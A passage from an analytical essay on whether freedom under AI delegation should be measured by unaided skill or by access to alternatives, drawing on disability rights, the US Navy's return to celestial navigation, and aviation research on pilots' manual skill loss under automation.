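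Adding up everything people can do alone would be an odd way to measure freedom. A subsistence farmer who builds his own house and treats his own illnesses would score very well, but most people would rather have the choices of a city-dweller who can do neither.

But the comparison with coats assumes that the buyer can tell whether the product is good. A man finds out a coat is too thin the first time he wears it in January, whereas the tenant might never learn that her claim was worth twice what she settled for. Medicines are a better comparison, because patients can't judge them either. They rely on pharmacists and regulators who can, so their freedom depends on somebody having the skill, even though they don't need it themselves. Coat buyers likewise depend on weavers still existing. If everyone handed complaint letters to AI, there might eventually be no person left to go to for help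 with one.

Smith himself feared that a worker who spent his life on a few simple operations would lose the habit of using his mind, and he wanted public support for schooling to prevent it. He worried about general understanding and saw no need for everyone to be able to weave. This suggests that the argument is convincing for particular products and services, but much less so for the judgement people use to choose among them.

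### The disability objection

A measure of unaided ability also seems to badly understate disabled people's exit options. A blind housing lawyer might write complaints that score 90 with a screen reader, software that reads text aloud, but score zero without it because she can't read the test's page of facts. A ranking by unassisted score would put her below the tenant and even the tenant's son, although she has far more control over a housing dispute than either of them. A wheelchair user would get a similar result on a test of reaching the shops without any aid.

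Some writing about AI treats this kind of result as a failure of the tool. *Stop Writing for Me* (2026) describes an AI tool that asks users questions and refuses to write for them, and reports that people kept asking themselves such questions after the tool was gone. The paper proposes performance without the tool as a main measure of success, and says that a tool which leaves users no better afterwards has "merely served as a prosthetic for production". That standard is reasonable for something meant to teach, but applied generally it would count every prosthetic as a failure, including those that give people most of their freedom of movement.

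Sen's approach doesn't support such a ranking. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach*, someone in a wheelchair can go only where the buildings are accessible, and the natural remedy is to change the buildings or provide better equipment. *When the wheelchair is not enough*, on wheelchairs and rehabilitation, accordingly looks beyond posture and mobility to the freedoms equipment gives people and the barriers that remain, but doesn't consider how far they could get without a wheelchair.

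The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities takes the same position in its *General comment No. 5* (2017). It defines independence as choice and control over one's own life, requires that people have the means to exercise them, and says that independent living should not be understood solely as the ability to carry out daily activities by oneself. For personal assistance, control means that the disabled person can hire from a variety of providers or act as the employer, and can decide who helps, when and how. The Committee treats having little or no influence over who provides help as one mark of an institution, even when the setting is a small group home.

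Philosophers have tried to answer the problem by treating some tools as part of the person. Cassinadri and Fasoli discuss Dana, a student with a learning disability who plans and makes decisions with a graphic organiser, a tool for setting out ideas visually. Caroline King argued that if Dana's thinking takes place only in her brain, then the more the organiser does, the less we can credit to her. She would be judged less capable than her classmates, even though the tool lets her do more. King, and later Karina Vold, took this as a moral reason to count such tools as parts of the mind.

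Cassinadri and Fasoli reply that this defence accepts the prejudice it is meant to oppose. It treats Dana's tool as part of her so that she doesn't depend on anything outside herself, but she needs that defence only if dependence would make her worth less. They argue that nobody's agency is independent of outside support, because everyone relies on a history of help from other people and tools. Their criticism strengthens the disability objection, which can now hold that the lawyer is no less free for depending on her screen reader every day, even if it is not part of her mind.

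### Whether the measure could concern control instead

A defender of the measure could reply that using an aid is worrying only when the user lacks control over it. A wheelchair user normally owns her chair and steers it herself, and she notices at once if it goes the wrong way. But the tenant's AI provider can change the system overnight, and the new version may steer her towards settlements without her noticing. Some aids for disabled people would also fail this test, which seems right. If only the manufacturer can unlock a powered wheelchair's software for repairs, the user has lost some control over the chair.

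The reply deals with the insult, since the lawyer can control her screen reader completely and still score zero without it. But it greatly weakens the case for a letter-writing test. Someone who wants to measure control should look at ownership, contract terms, repair and the number of competing suppliers, and the test measures none of these. Personal skill matters only where control requires it, mainly in giving instructions and noticing bad results. A test of that skill could let everyone keep their aids. Candidates might read six AI drafts, two of them with harmful advice, and say which they would send.

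A person with an intellectual disability may also want help judging the drafts. The Committee says that people who need personal assistance can choose how much control over it they exercise themselves. An index that required everyone to judge unaided would repeat the mistake of testing unassisted ability, but for a different skill.

Another possible fix is to withdraw only the system in question. The lawyer would keep her screen reader and lose the AI that drafts letters. This works for her because the two are separate products, but a dyslexic tenant may use the same AI system both to read the agreement and to write the complaint. No test can remove the labour-saving tool he uses without also removing his assistive device.

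The World Health Organization's classification of disability, the ICF, suggests a better solution. It grades activities both by performance and by capacity without assistance, according to the encyclopedia article *International Classification of Functioning, Disability and Health*. It also records whether a person's surroundings help or hinder her. WHO's *How to use the ICF* (2013) warns against inferring one of these from another, such as concluding that someone takes less part in life because she has difficulty with some tasks. It advises collecting the data separately and then looking for connections.

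An unassisted score could have the same status. Combined with information about a person's aids and how secure they are, it helps show what would happen if she lost one. The disability objection rules out using the score to measure how free she is, but it is no reason to leave the score out of the record.

### Abilities that exist only with AI

People can do some things with AI that nobody could do alone. Hernández-Orallo and Vold expect AI to find categories in data that humans could never have found, and to explain them well enough for people to use in their own reasoning. They point out that this goes beyond the comparison between Otto and Inga, because no one has a mental process that the tool could match. A more ordinary example would be a tenant who has an AI system compare her case with forty thousand tribunal decisions in a minute.

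She could not do this before she had the system, and she can't do it without the system now. She has therefore lost no ability through disuse, and her son hasn't missed learning anything he would otherwise have learned. An unassisted test would give her, her son and everyone else in the country a score of zero.

People can still come to depend on such an ability. If landlords' lawyers all search the forty thousand decisions, a tenant who can't search them will lose disputes she used to win. A measure of access would detect this dependence, which a measure of skill would miss. This is probably the best reason to include access in any index, even for someone who thinks personal skill matters more.

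The category is smaller than it first appears, though. People wrote formal letters, planned their weeks and checked bills long before AI. Other abilities are new to one person but not to people in general. A woman of fifty who deals with her landlord through AI translation has gained an ability without losing one. If her daughter doesn't bother to learn the language at school because the translation is so good, that is never-skilling.

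New abilities can also depend on old ones. In another example from Hernández-Orallo and Vold, a person translates between two languages she knows a little, with help from an AI system. Together they can produce a better translation than either could alone, because she recognises the system's mistakes. This joint ability is new, but it gets worse if she forgets what she knew of the languages.

### What a measure of access would record

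In their version of Sen's model, London and Heidari count a resource as accessible only if a person can obtain it with what she already has, for example by paying for it or borrowing it from a library. They also treat knowing how to use an AI system as a resource. A rival product that the tenant can't afford, or can't work out how to use, would therefore not count as an alternative.

Suppose again that a complaint needs a score of 50 to get a proper answer, and that the tenant can spend at most £50 and one week on finding another way to write it. Her alternatives might look like this:

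| Alternative | Letter score | Money | Time until the letter is ready | Usable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another AI provider | 90 | £20 | One evening | Yes |
| Open-weight model on her laptop | 75 | None | Two weeks, mostly learning to set it up | No |
| Tenants' advice service | 80 | None | Three weeks' wait | No |
| Solicitor | 95 | £400 | Four days | No |
| Writing it herself | 60 | None | Two evenings | Yes |

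She has five alternatives, but only two are usable in practice. Her own letter is the cheapest of these, and the other AI provider is the quickest. Her son has the same list, but his own letter scores 20, which leaves him with one usable alternative. A measure of access therefore includes personal skill as one row among several. The dispute with those who count skill separately is about whether that row deserves extra weight.

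The results depend heavily on the limits. Given a month, the tenant could also use the open-weight model and the advice service, for a total of four alternatives. An index would therefore need at least two versions, one for a sudden loss and one for a planned departure. It would also have to count two companies as one alternative if both resell the same model.

Switching costs include whatever she has to leave behind. After two years, the AI system may hold the only convenient record of when she first reported the leak, along with her earlier letters and the landlord's replies. Hernández-Orallo and Vold expect AI extenders to learn about their users and adapt to them, so a new provider's system would start with less information about her. Leaving becomes harder as the old system adapts to her, even if the subscription costs the same.

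Switching is easier if she can export her records in a form that another system reads. There are some signs of common formats. *Gradual Cognitive Externalization* (2026) lists an open standard for portable "skills" for AI agents, which competing products including GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and Gemini CLI have adopted. These products are mostly for programmers, and a format for skills doesn't by itself transfer anyone's personal history.

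Much of this information is cheaper to collect than test scores. A statistical office could gather prices, contract terms and export options without testing anyone. To find out whether the alternatives work in practice, it could run a switching test that gives a sample of people an unfamiliar system, a copy of their exported records and one afternoon, then asks them to produce a letter. Markers would score the letters as in a withdrawal test. If these letters scored much lower than ones the same people produced with their usual system, switching would be harder than it appears from the price lists.

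## The case for keeping fallback skill in trained groups

According to the third view of unassisted ability, a society needs enough people who can do each important task unaided, in jobs where others can reach them, and everyone else may delegate the task and forget how to do it. This view extends the arrangement that patients have with pharmacists and regulators to work that people now give to AI.

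The main advantage of relying on trained groups is that it takes less practice time overall. If an adult needs ten hours of practice a year to stay able to write a sound housing complaint, keeping 40 million adults in practice would take 400 million hours a year, mostly from people who never have a dispute. It would take half a million hours a year to give 5,000 housing advisers a hundred hours of practice each. The advisers would probably write better letters too, and an examiner could test every one of them.

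*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes that governments preserve fallback skill for a whole economy by paying for "flight simulators for work", in which experts practise on artificial emergencies. These experts would form a "strategic human capital reserve" able to check AI systems independently in a crisis. Governments already subsidise such training in aviation, medicine and defence, and the paper proposes extending it to cybersecurity, emergency response and running infrastructure.

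### What makes a fallback real

*The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) sets out what would have to be true for an organisation's emergency plan to say credibly that staff will take over if the AI fails. The paper is about British financial firms, which must already decide how much disruption to each important service is tolerable and show that they can stay within that limit.

Shelby sorts AI systems by what would happen if a firm lost them. A system is substitutable if the firm could adopt another model or provider in reasonable time. It is degradable if the firm could continue at a lower standard, with staff working by hand or a computer applying fixed rules. It is irreducible if there is no workable alternative and the service would stop.

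Under Shelby's fallback doctrine, a manual path counts only if the firm has people to run it who can still do the work without the AI and who practise often enough to stay able. If a firm has closed its manual process or let it decline, Shelby calls the fallback "fictional" and treats the system as irreducible, regardless of the firm's records.

A fallback can stop working without anyone deciding to abolish it. In one of Shelby's examples, an AI assistant answers customers' first questions, and the firm keeps a contact centre with enough staff to take over. The assistant works well, so the firm is tempted to cut the centre's staff. Customers don't notice the cuts, but after enough of them the remaining staff could no longer handle the calls.

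The staff may also have to take over when an AI system is still answering promptly but its answers have got worse. A firm that monitors only for outages will miss this, so Shelby wants firms to decide in advance how many wrong answers count as a failure. A housing advice service that followed this doctrine would need advisers who could write letters unaided and a routine for checking the quality of the AI's letters.

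### How the US Navy dropped celestial navigation and brought it back

Shelby's examples are invented, but the US Navy has been through something similar with celestial navigation, which is finding a ship's position from the angles of the sun, moon, planets and stars. According to AP's *Naval Academy reinstates celestial navigation*, the Academy cut its required course in 1998 after a review found it outdated. The programme that trains officers at civilian universities stopped teaching the subject in 2000. The Academy dropped its remaining instruction in 2006, and training in the fleet ended the same year.

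The Navy had sensible reasons to stop teaching celestial navigation. GPS gives a position to within feet, while a skilled navigator with a sextant gets to within about a mile and a half. Officers also had to learn a complicated electronic charting system. In KPBS's *U.S. Navy Brings Back Navigation By The Stars For Officers* (2016), the admiral in charge of training said "we don't have infinite training time available".

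The Navy brought back celestial navigation because it had come to depend on GPS, whose signal an enemy could jam or hack. Ships' navigators began learning the skill again in 2011, and the Naval Academy resumed teaching it in summer 2015 at the direction of the Chief of Naval Operations. Arneson (2015) adds in *Charting a New Course*, the Navy's own account, that ordinary faults such as electrical failures and satellite malfunctions could also leave a ship without GPS.

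The US Naval Academy began with three hours of theory on celestial navigation, too little to make anyone skilled with a sextant. An instructor at the US Merchant Marine Academy, which mainly trains officers for civilian ships and had never stopped teaching the subject, shared his materials with the Naval Academy. In 2016 Harts, the commander of the destroyer USS Benfold, asked four Merchant Marine Academy students to work with his crew on a voyage from Japan to Guam without GPS. He admits in *CelNav: US Merchant Marine Cadets Help Navy Knock Rust Off Sextants* that he was too rusty to teach the skill himself. The ship covered 1,341 miles and never strayed more than four miles from its planned track.

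If the Merchant Marine Academy had dropped celestial navigation as well, the Navy would have had a harder time. A foundation that once kept more than 500 experienced celestial navigators in touch with one another closed in 2002, AP reports, because, according to its founder, the old navigators had died.

Teaching the skill did not by itself give the Navy a working fallback. Since 2015, Navy rules have required every ship to complete a "day's work" in celestial navigation every day. *Ships Must Practice Celestial Navigation* (O'Donnell and Chlaupek, 2025) reports that O'Donnell asked more than 1,000 students on the Navy's courses for navigators and their assistants whether they had ever completed one. Fewer than half had, and most admitted that celestial navigation was the first thing they dropped when administrative work piled up. The poll was informal, and O'Donnell is an instructor who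 wants more practice, but the people he asked are responsible for keeping the skill on everyone else's behalf. By Shelby's standard, the fallback on many ships was probably fictional.

O'Donnell and Chlaupek also describe what a real fallback requires. In February 2022 they sailed on the USS Essex from Hawaii to San Diego, more than 1,800 nautical miles in five days, and the bridge team used no electronic navigation. The team had practised on two earlier ocean crossings, comparing their star positions with GPS. The ship was five miles off track after the first day and stayed within two miles after that. But O'Donnell and Chlaupek each spent about 18 hours a day on or near the bridge, so even a well-practised fallback can be exhausting to use.

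The U.S. Department of War's *Graduates of Navy's Surface Navigation Course Steer Fleet* reports that the Navy has since lengthened its course for navigators and their assistants from five weeks in 2025 to seven, and now requires ships to practise celestial navigation on open-ocean crossings. In it, O'Donnell says that students who learn the paper methods first are quicker to notice when the electronic chart looks wrong. If so, the skill is useful even when GPS works.

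A large organisation can restore a skill it has abandoned, but the Navy began restoring navigation by the stars in 2011 and was still expanding the training fifteen years later, even with textbooks and a neighbouring school to learn from. *AI Debris* (2026) uses the term "capability debris" for what an organisation may find when it removes an AI system: too few skilled staff, lost unwritten knowledge, and little confidence in human decisions. Work that depends heavily on unwritten knowledge would probably be harder to restore than navigation by the stars.

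### How much skill to keep, and who pays for it

Only some of a ship's crew need to know how to use a sextant. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues make the same point about AI in their account of governable dependence, arguing that a person's role determines which skills she should keep. She needs a skill if others expect her to use it to interpret, contest or supervise what an AI system produces, recover from the system's failure, or take responsibility for the result. An adviser who approves AI drafts therefore has to be able to find mistakes in them, but a colleague who books appointments does not. They warn that a person can stay formally "in the loop" while losing the practical ability to intervene.

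Somebody still has to decide which skills a given role needs. For some jobs, regulators have. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, describe the American rule for nuclear reactor operators, who must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter to keep their active status. An operator who falls short has to complete 40 supervised hours before returning, and every operator takes an annual test. (Airline pilots must meet a similar rule on recent landings.)

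Counting shifts shows that people have practised, but not that they could catch an error. Gan and Gan start instead from the share of errors that staff must be able to catch when an automated checker fails, and from how long they must keep this up before new training takes effect. Suppose an advice service needs the skill of ten fully practised advisers in an emergency. New training counts only from the fourth month, and the service loses a tenth of its existing skill each month. On Gan and Gan's accounting it has to start with the skill of 13.7 advisers, because

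$$13.7 \times 0.9^3 \approx 10.$$

A service that started with ten and promised to retrain would fall short before the training took effect.

Better AI can make an organisation keep less skill in reserve. In a numerical example, Gan and Gan compare organisations whose automated checkers differ in quality:

| | Errors caught while the checker works | Errors caught when it first fails |
|---|---|---|
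| Weakest checker | 86.8% | 75.0% |
| Best checker | 99.3% | 21.5% |

In this model, the organisation gives up practice without anyone being careless. Once the checker catches nearly all errors, extra human skill prevents few more, so practice is no longer worth its cost. Requiring staff to be able to catch at least half of all errors whenever the checker fails would raise the organisation's costs by about 15 per cent. These figures come from chosen assumptions, not a real workplace, and the result also depends on people and the checker catching many of the same errors. Some tools make expert interpretation more valuable, and an organisation using one would have more reason to keep its experts in practice.

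Employers also have reason to keep the reserve small because workers can take their skill to a competitor. Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, model a firm whose AI is better than its workers when it functions but sometimes fails. Giving work to a person lowers output today but leaves the firm with a more skilled worker later. If workers can't leave, the firm gives the most practice to the least skilled, who have the most room to improve. If they can leave, it may favour the most skilled instead, because the chance to build valuable skills helps to attract them. Mobility reduces total practice when workers care little about what a job will teach them, but not necessarily when they care a great deal. One firm may also train people while its rival hires from the same pool.

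In every version, the firm considers only its own output and recruitment. It has no reason to count the benefit to a tenant who isn't its customer but would need help on a day when many AI systems were down. A society that wants a reserve of people who can work unassisted on such days would probably have to require it by law, as it does for reactor operators, or pay for it.

### What a trained group cannot do for the individual

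A sailor can rely on the navigator because they are on the same ship and both want to reach port. A tenant has a much looser relationship with an advice service. The service already has a three-week queue on an ordinary day, and an AI outage would send it everyone who normally uses AI. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (2025) points out that a fallback has to work when time is short and the person best able to help may be busy elsewhere.

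Suppose 4,000 of the country's 5,000 advisers can write a good letter unaided, and each can manage five urgent ones a day. If an outage leaves 100,000 people with a letter due that day, the advisers can write only 20,000. This reduced service might satisfy a regulator, but four out of five people would miss their deadline. Anyone tracking this kind of fallback would need to compare the likely demand in an emergency with the number of advisers who pass an unaided test and how much each can do in a day.

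A reserve of trained people is meant for temporary outages and is less suited to other reasons for leaving an AI system. A small group of experts can't write letters indefinitely for everyone who dislikes a provider's terms, and an adviser can correct an AI's bad advice to a tenant only if the tenant suspects a problem and asks.

When she asks the adviser for help, she depends on the adviser instead of the AI company. If the local service is the last place that can prepare a complaint without AI, it can choose which complaints to take. The council that funds it may also be her landlord. To be free by Pettit's standard, she would need a right to be served, or several services to choose from.

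Trained groups also need recruits. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* warns that if AI takes over entry-level work, beginners will lose the practice that makes them experts. A trainee adviser who never learned at school to put a case in writing would have even more to learn. A society that lets ordinary skill disappear may therefore struggle to replace the members of its trained groups, so the third view seems to require more widespread skill than it first appears to.

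The case for keeping fallback skill in trained groups is weakest for private decisions. Most people will never operate a reactor, but every adult is expected to take responsibility for her own money, health and relationships. By the role test in governable dependence, this responsibility seems a good reason for her to keep some skill at these decisions. A financial adviser can tell her that a pension has high fees, and a doctor can compare the risks of two treatments. But whether to accept a side effect that would end her career, or lend her brother money again, depends on what matters to her, and no trained group can maintain that judgement for her. Many such decisions are also too small or too private to take to a professional. She might ask a friend, but the friend may have left the same kind of decision to AI.

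### Questions of fact that divide the three views

The three views differ partly over what is valuable, and evidence can't settle that. But they also rest on different assumptions about three matters of fact:

- Does using AI erode skill? If people can delegate a task for years and still do it well, the tenant keeps her exit option at no cost. If they can't, she loses it without noticing, and so may the advisers who were supposed to keep the skill for her, since they use AI every day too.
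- How quickly does a lost skill return? If an afternoon's practice is enough, most people can safely let a skill lapse and relearn it when their provider changes its terms. If it takes months, somebody has to have the skill before the trouble starts. Someone who never learned it has nothing to regain, so the answer for her son may differ from the answer for the tenant.
- When one provider fails, is another available? If so, access to tools will cover most emergencies, and personal skill matters mainly for judging advice. If competing products run on the same model or in the same data centres, they may all fail together, and the tenant will need either her own skill or somebody else's.

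## What pilots lose when automation does the flying

Aviation has some of the oldest evidence on whether people lose a skill when a machine does the work for them. An airliner's autopilot moves the controls, while its flight management computer works out the route and follows it. Pilots spend most of a flight supervising these systems, but they have to take over if one fails.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this arrangement tends to go wrong in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants that also draws on aviation. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate whatever they can and leave people the rest, which usually includes taking over in an emergency. But control skills deteriorate without use, so an operator who was once experienced may be inexperienced after years of watching a machine. When he does take over, something has probably gone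 wrong, so he needs more skill than usual, and he may have to act before he knows what state the plant is in. People who ran plants by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant's state.

Knowledge fades too, because people most easily recall what they use often. Bainbridge reported a concern that operators were coping with automated plants only because they had learned the work on manual ones, and that later operators, without that experience, would never acquire the skill.

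Lisanne Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand briefly each shift, or giving them simulator practice if that wasn't possible. But a simulator can't reproduce a fault nobody has foreseen, so training for extreme situations has to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. Her "final irony" was that the most successful automation may need the most spending on training, because its operators get so little practice at work.

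### A crash after the autopilot disconnected

On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. According to BEA's *Final Report* (2012), the official French investigation, the speed readings became wrong and the autopilot disconnected while the captain was out of the cockpit. The two co-pilots destabilised the aircraft with inappropriate control inputs and didn't connect the loss of speed readings with the procedure for handling it. The crew never recognised that the aircraft had stalled, meaning its wings had lost much of their lift. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the readings failed, and all 228 people on board died.

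The accident fits Bainbridge's description closely, but it is weak evidence that automation erodes skill. FlightGlobal quotes the investigators blaming the excessive inputs on startle and emotional shock, made worse by a lack of training in the delicate handling needed at high altitude. If the co-pilots never properly learned to fly by hand at that height, their case was closer to never-skilling than to deskilling. In May 2026 a Paris appeals court convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter. Airways reports that the court counted inadequate pilot training among the known risks that should have been addressed sooner. Airbus (2026) said it would appeal to France's highest court.

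### Which skills last

Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them flying for four months and then retested them to find out which flying skills fade. The pilots still scanned the instruments and moved the controls well, but they had become significantly worse at remembering the steps of a procedure, tracking which steps they had completed and picturing where the aircraft was.

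Airline pilots who use automation can still switch the systems off to practise flying, or keep up mentally by following what the systems do. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested whether this is enough to retain their skills. They recruited 16 active Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines, who had flown an average of 17,844 hours in their careers and 623 in the past year. The pilots flew a NASA simulator into Memphis, an airport most of them had never used. Each had a co-pilot who was working with the researchers and carried out instructions but did not point out mistakes as a real colleague would.

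The researchers first tested how well pilots controlled the aircraft while the flight management computer still supplied the route. Pilots flew with the autopilot on, then by hand with a flight director (a display that shows which way to steer), and then by hand without one. The researchers counted an error when the aircraft strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed, more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude, or so far off course that the indicator reached the end of its scale. They tested the autopilot only on the arrival because they expected little variation elsewhere.

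| Errors in controlling the aircraft | Autopilot | By hand with flight director | By hand without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival: course | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Arrival: speed | 4 of 48 | 11 of 48 | 7 of 48 |
| Arrival: altitude | 1 of 48 | 5 of 48 | 5 of 48 |
| Approach: sideways position | – | 0 of 16 | 1 of 16 |
| Approach: angle of descent | – | 0 of 16 | 2 of 16 |
| Approach: speed | – | 0 of 48 | 3 of 48 |
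| Approach: altitude | – | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| Abandoned landing: course | – | 1 of 16 | 2 of 16 |
| Abandoned landing: speed | – | 2 of 32 | 12 of 32 |
| Abandoned landing: altitude | – | 0 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

Only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. Even so, they made few errors on the approach, and the differences on the arrival were not statistically significant. But after an abandoned landing, when the pilot has to climb away and do several things quickly, speed-control errors rose from 2 in 32 with the flight director to 12 in 32 without it. (The paper's text reverses this comparison, but its odds ratio of 9 matches the table.) Casner and colleagues concluded that pilots had kept their control skills reasonably well, which seems fair for routine flying but generous for this manoeuvre.

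The researchers then took away the flight management computer, so the pilots had to navigate by radio beacons and paper charts. All 16 said they had trained thoroughly in this when they learned to fly, and none still practised it.

| Task without the flight management computer | Errors |
|---|---|
| Tuning the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Flying to the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Keeping to assigned altitudes | 5 of 32 |
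| Keeping to assigned speeds | 0 of 32 |
| Setting the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
| Identifying the point at which to abandon the landing | 7 of 16 |
| Staying above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Flying the right heading after abandoning the landing | 6 of 16 |

Only one pilot made none of these errors. Nearly all of them could tune the beacon and fly to it, so they remembered how the equipment worked, but they had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. Four pilots read an altitude from the chart, said it aloud and then failed to descend to it.

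Finally, the researchers secretly disabled the warnings that would normally report instrument faults, then introduced three faults. One altimeter lagged behind the true altitude, one heading indicator showed the wrong heading, and then every airspeed reading in the cockpit became wrong.

| Pilots, out of 16 | Altimeter | Heading | Airspeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said something was wrong | 16 | 15 | 16 |
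| Checked other instruments | 11 | 10 | 15 |
| Diagnosed the fault | 13 | 9 | 15 |
| Left the assigned altitude or heading, or came near a stall | 12 | 6 | 15 |

For the first two faults, another cockpit instrument was working correctly. All five pilots who failed to check the other altimeters strayed from their altitude. The airspeed fault resembled the one on flight 447, and no instrument could show the correct airspeed. Eight pilots triggered no more than two stall warnings before resolving the problem, but the other eight triggered between four and thirteen. Pilots who had practised handling confusing instrument readings in their airline's training did no better, perhaps because such training tends to repeat a few familiar failures.

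These tables don't show how much skill any pilot had lost. Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores and no comparison group of pilots who had navigated by hand throughout their careers. Some of the navigation tasks may always have been harder than steering. The evidence that these skills faded is the pilots' own accounts of their early training and the similarity to the results of Mengelkoch and colleagues, who knew that their pilots had been proficient. Together, the two studies are fairly good evidence that pilots keep their skill at controlling the aircraft longer than their skill at navigation and fault-finding, though neither gives a reliable figure for the loss.

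### The monitoring problem

Bainbridge thought people were poor at monitoring machines, so checking a machine's work may not keep a person's own skill in practice. Even highly motivated people can't watch for a rare event for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

She also saw that even an attentive operator can't check every decision made by a computer that can weigh more information and decide faster than he can. He has to judge whether the results look acceptable, but if the company installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear how he can judge them. The tenant is in the same position when her AI system is better at housing law than she is.

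To measure how closely pilots followed the automation, Casner and colleagues asked them roughly every two minutes what they were thinking about. Pilots were thinking about something unrelated to the flight 20 per cent of the time on autopilot, 12 per cent when they flew by hand with the flight director and 7 per cent when they flew by hand without it. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings during the airspeed fault (0.76).

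The researchers suggest that pilots keep their cognitive skills if they actively follow what the automation does, and lose them if they don't. This is plausible, but a correlation among 16 pilots can't establish it. Pilots who were inattentive in the simulator may have made mistakes for that reason alone, or they may have learned the skills less thoroughly to begin with.

If the explanation is right, trained groups who are supposed to preserve the ability to work without AI would not necessarily do so by checking its work. A housing adviser who approves AI drafts all day might not be practising her own skills. She would probably need to work out her own answer before reading each draft, much as airlines expect pilots to make their own rough calculation when the computer chooses a new point to begin the descent.

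When an instrument was faulty, almost every pilot noticed that something was wrong, but many then failed to compare instruments or stay on course. A test in which people only flag suspicious AI drafts could therefore overestimate their ability to supervise. They should also have to find the error and decide what to do about it.

### Recent practice and time away

Ebbatson, Harris and colleagues (2010) studied how airline pilots' aircraft handling relates to their recent flying. Casner and colleagues describe the problem in both studies as rustiness and say few of the errors were serious enough to matter in operation. A paper published by ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, quotes a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann in which first officers on the Airbus A340 generally had more difficulty than those on the A320. The A340 flies long-haul routes, so its pilots make fewer landings per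 flying hour. The two groups may also have differed in other ways.

*Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), compared eight pilots who met the rules on recent experience with eight who had not flown for 6 to 12 months and eight who had not flown for 12 to 24. Each flew seven scenarios on a simulated trip from Phoenix to Los Angeles. Because the study measured the effects of not flying at all, it can't show how automation affects pilots who fly every week. It also left out equipment failures, which gave Casner's pilots so much trouble.

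Knowledge of the automation itself, such as how the autopilot's modes interact with the flight management system, seemed to fade most. Pilots often remembered what information they wanted but couldn't find the right page. They still knew the basic principles of how the aircraft flies, and those who had often used the two airports remembered the local traffic and terrain. So using a tool is also a skill that needs practice. This matters for the view that access is what counts, because a tenant who hasn't used a rival AI system for two years may be slow to get good work out of it when she needs it.

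Half of the 24 pilots programmed a holding pattern (a loop flown while waiting to land) incorrectly, and current pilots did no better than those who had been away. If the researchers had tested only the absent pilots, they might have blamed the absence. The pilots also misjudged their own ability. One who had been away for more than a year admitted to having "had the comfort and confidence but not the performance". The Flight Safety Foundation similarly describes airline pilots whose manual skills, when tested, were worse than they had thought. Asking people in a survey whether they could manage without AI would probably have the same problem.

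### How aviation keeps track of the skill

Recency rules are the easiest method to enforce, because they require only a logbook. An American airline pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days. Outside the airlines, as Casner and colleagues explain, a pilot can still fly alone in good visibility after almost two years without flying, but loses the right to fly on instruments after six months. The shorter limit reflects the finding that cognitive skills need more frequent practice. But meeting a recency rule shows only that a pilot has flown. The 16 pilots in Casner's study were flying for airlines every month, and 15 of them still made navigation errors.

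Simulator checks test performance directly. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (Advisory Circular 120-123, 2022) lists manoeuvres that American airline pilots must fly by hand in training, including stall recovery, an approach with a failed engine and flight with unreliable airspeed readings. It warns that pilots know many of these exercises so well that the results may not measure their underlying skill. It therefore recommends adding unexpected tests, such as a visual approach from 20 miles out without a flight director, automatic thrust or guidance from air traffic control.

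Airlines can also learn about pilots' manual flying from ordinary flights, because aircraft record their speed, altitude and control movements. At one airline outside Europe, these records showed that 25 to 30 per cent of pilots applied a lot of rudder after disconnecting the autopilot on approach. According to Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), the landings that followed were not necessarily bad, so a pass-or-fail check could easily have missed the habit. The FAA advises airlines to combine flight data with check results, surveys, voluntary reports and observers in the cockpit.

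The FAA also wants pilots to practise on normal flights, sometimes by flying the whole departure or arrival by hand. It advises against quotas such as ten hours a month unless validated evidence supports them. *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), a bulletin from the European regulator EASA, is more cautious. It encourages hand-flying on passenger flights "when feasible" and asks airlines to assess carefully when to allow it. Neither the FAA's guidance nor the bulletin is binding. In Europe, some airlines require full automation except at take-off and landing, while others encourage pilots to switch it off whenever possible below a certain height.

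### Why pilots avoid practising

Many pilots have limited freedom to practise flying by hand. AirlineRatings' *Cockpit automation leading to airline industry complacency* cites a 2019 International Air Transport Association survey in which only 36 per cent of pilots said their airline's policy supported manual flying without restrictions. Flying's *Union Urges 'Back-to-Basics' Approach to Pilot Skills* reports that in the United States, the Air Line Pilots Association has called for pilots to fly by hand regularly throughout their careers. The union also opposes single-pilot airliners, so it has an interest in stressing human skill.

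In late 2025 Sunjoo Advani, who heads a training consultancy, presented the firm's survey of airlines in a talk he had developed with Kathy Abbott of the FAA. The survey covered either 22 or 23 airlines (Halldale gives both figures), and its respondents included chief pilots and heads of training. Thirty per cent admitted they had limited knowledge of their pilots' manual proficiency. Every European airline claimed to have this knowledge, but Advani doubted this because some said their safety department monitored manual proficiency rather than their training department.

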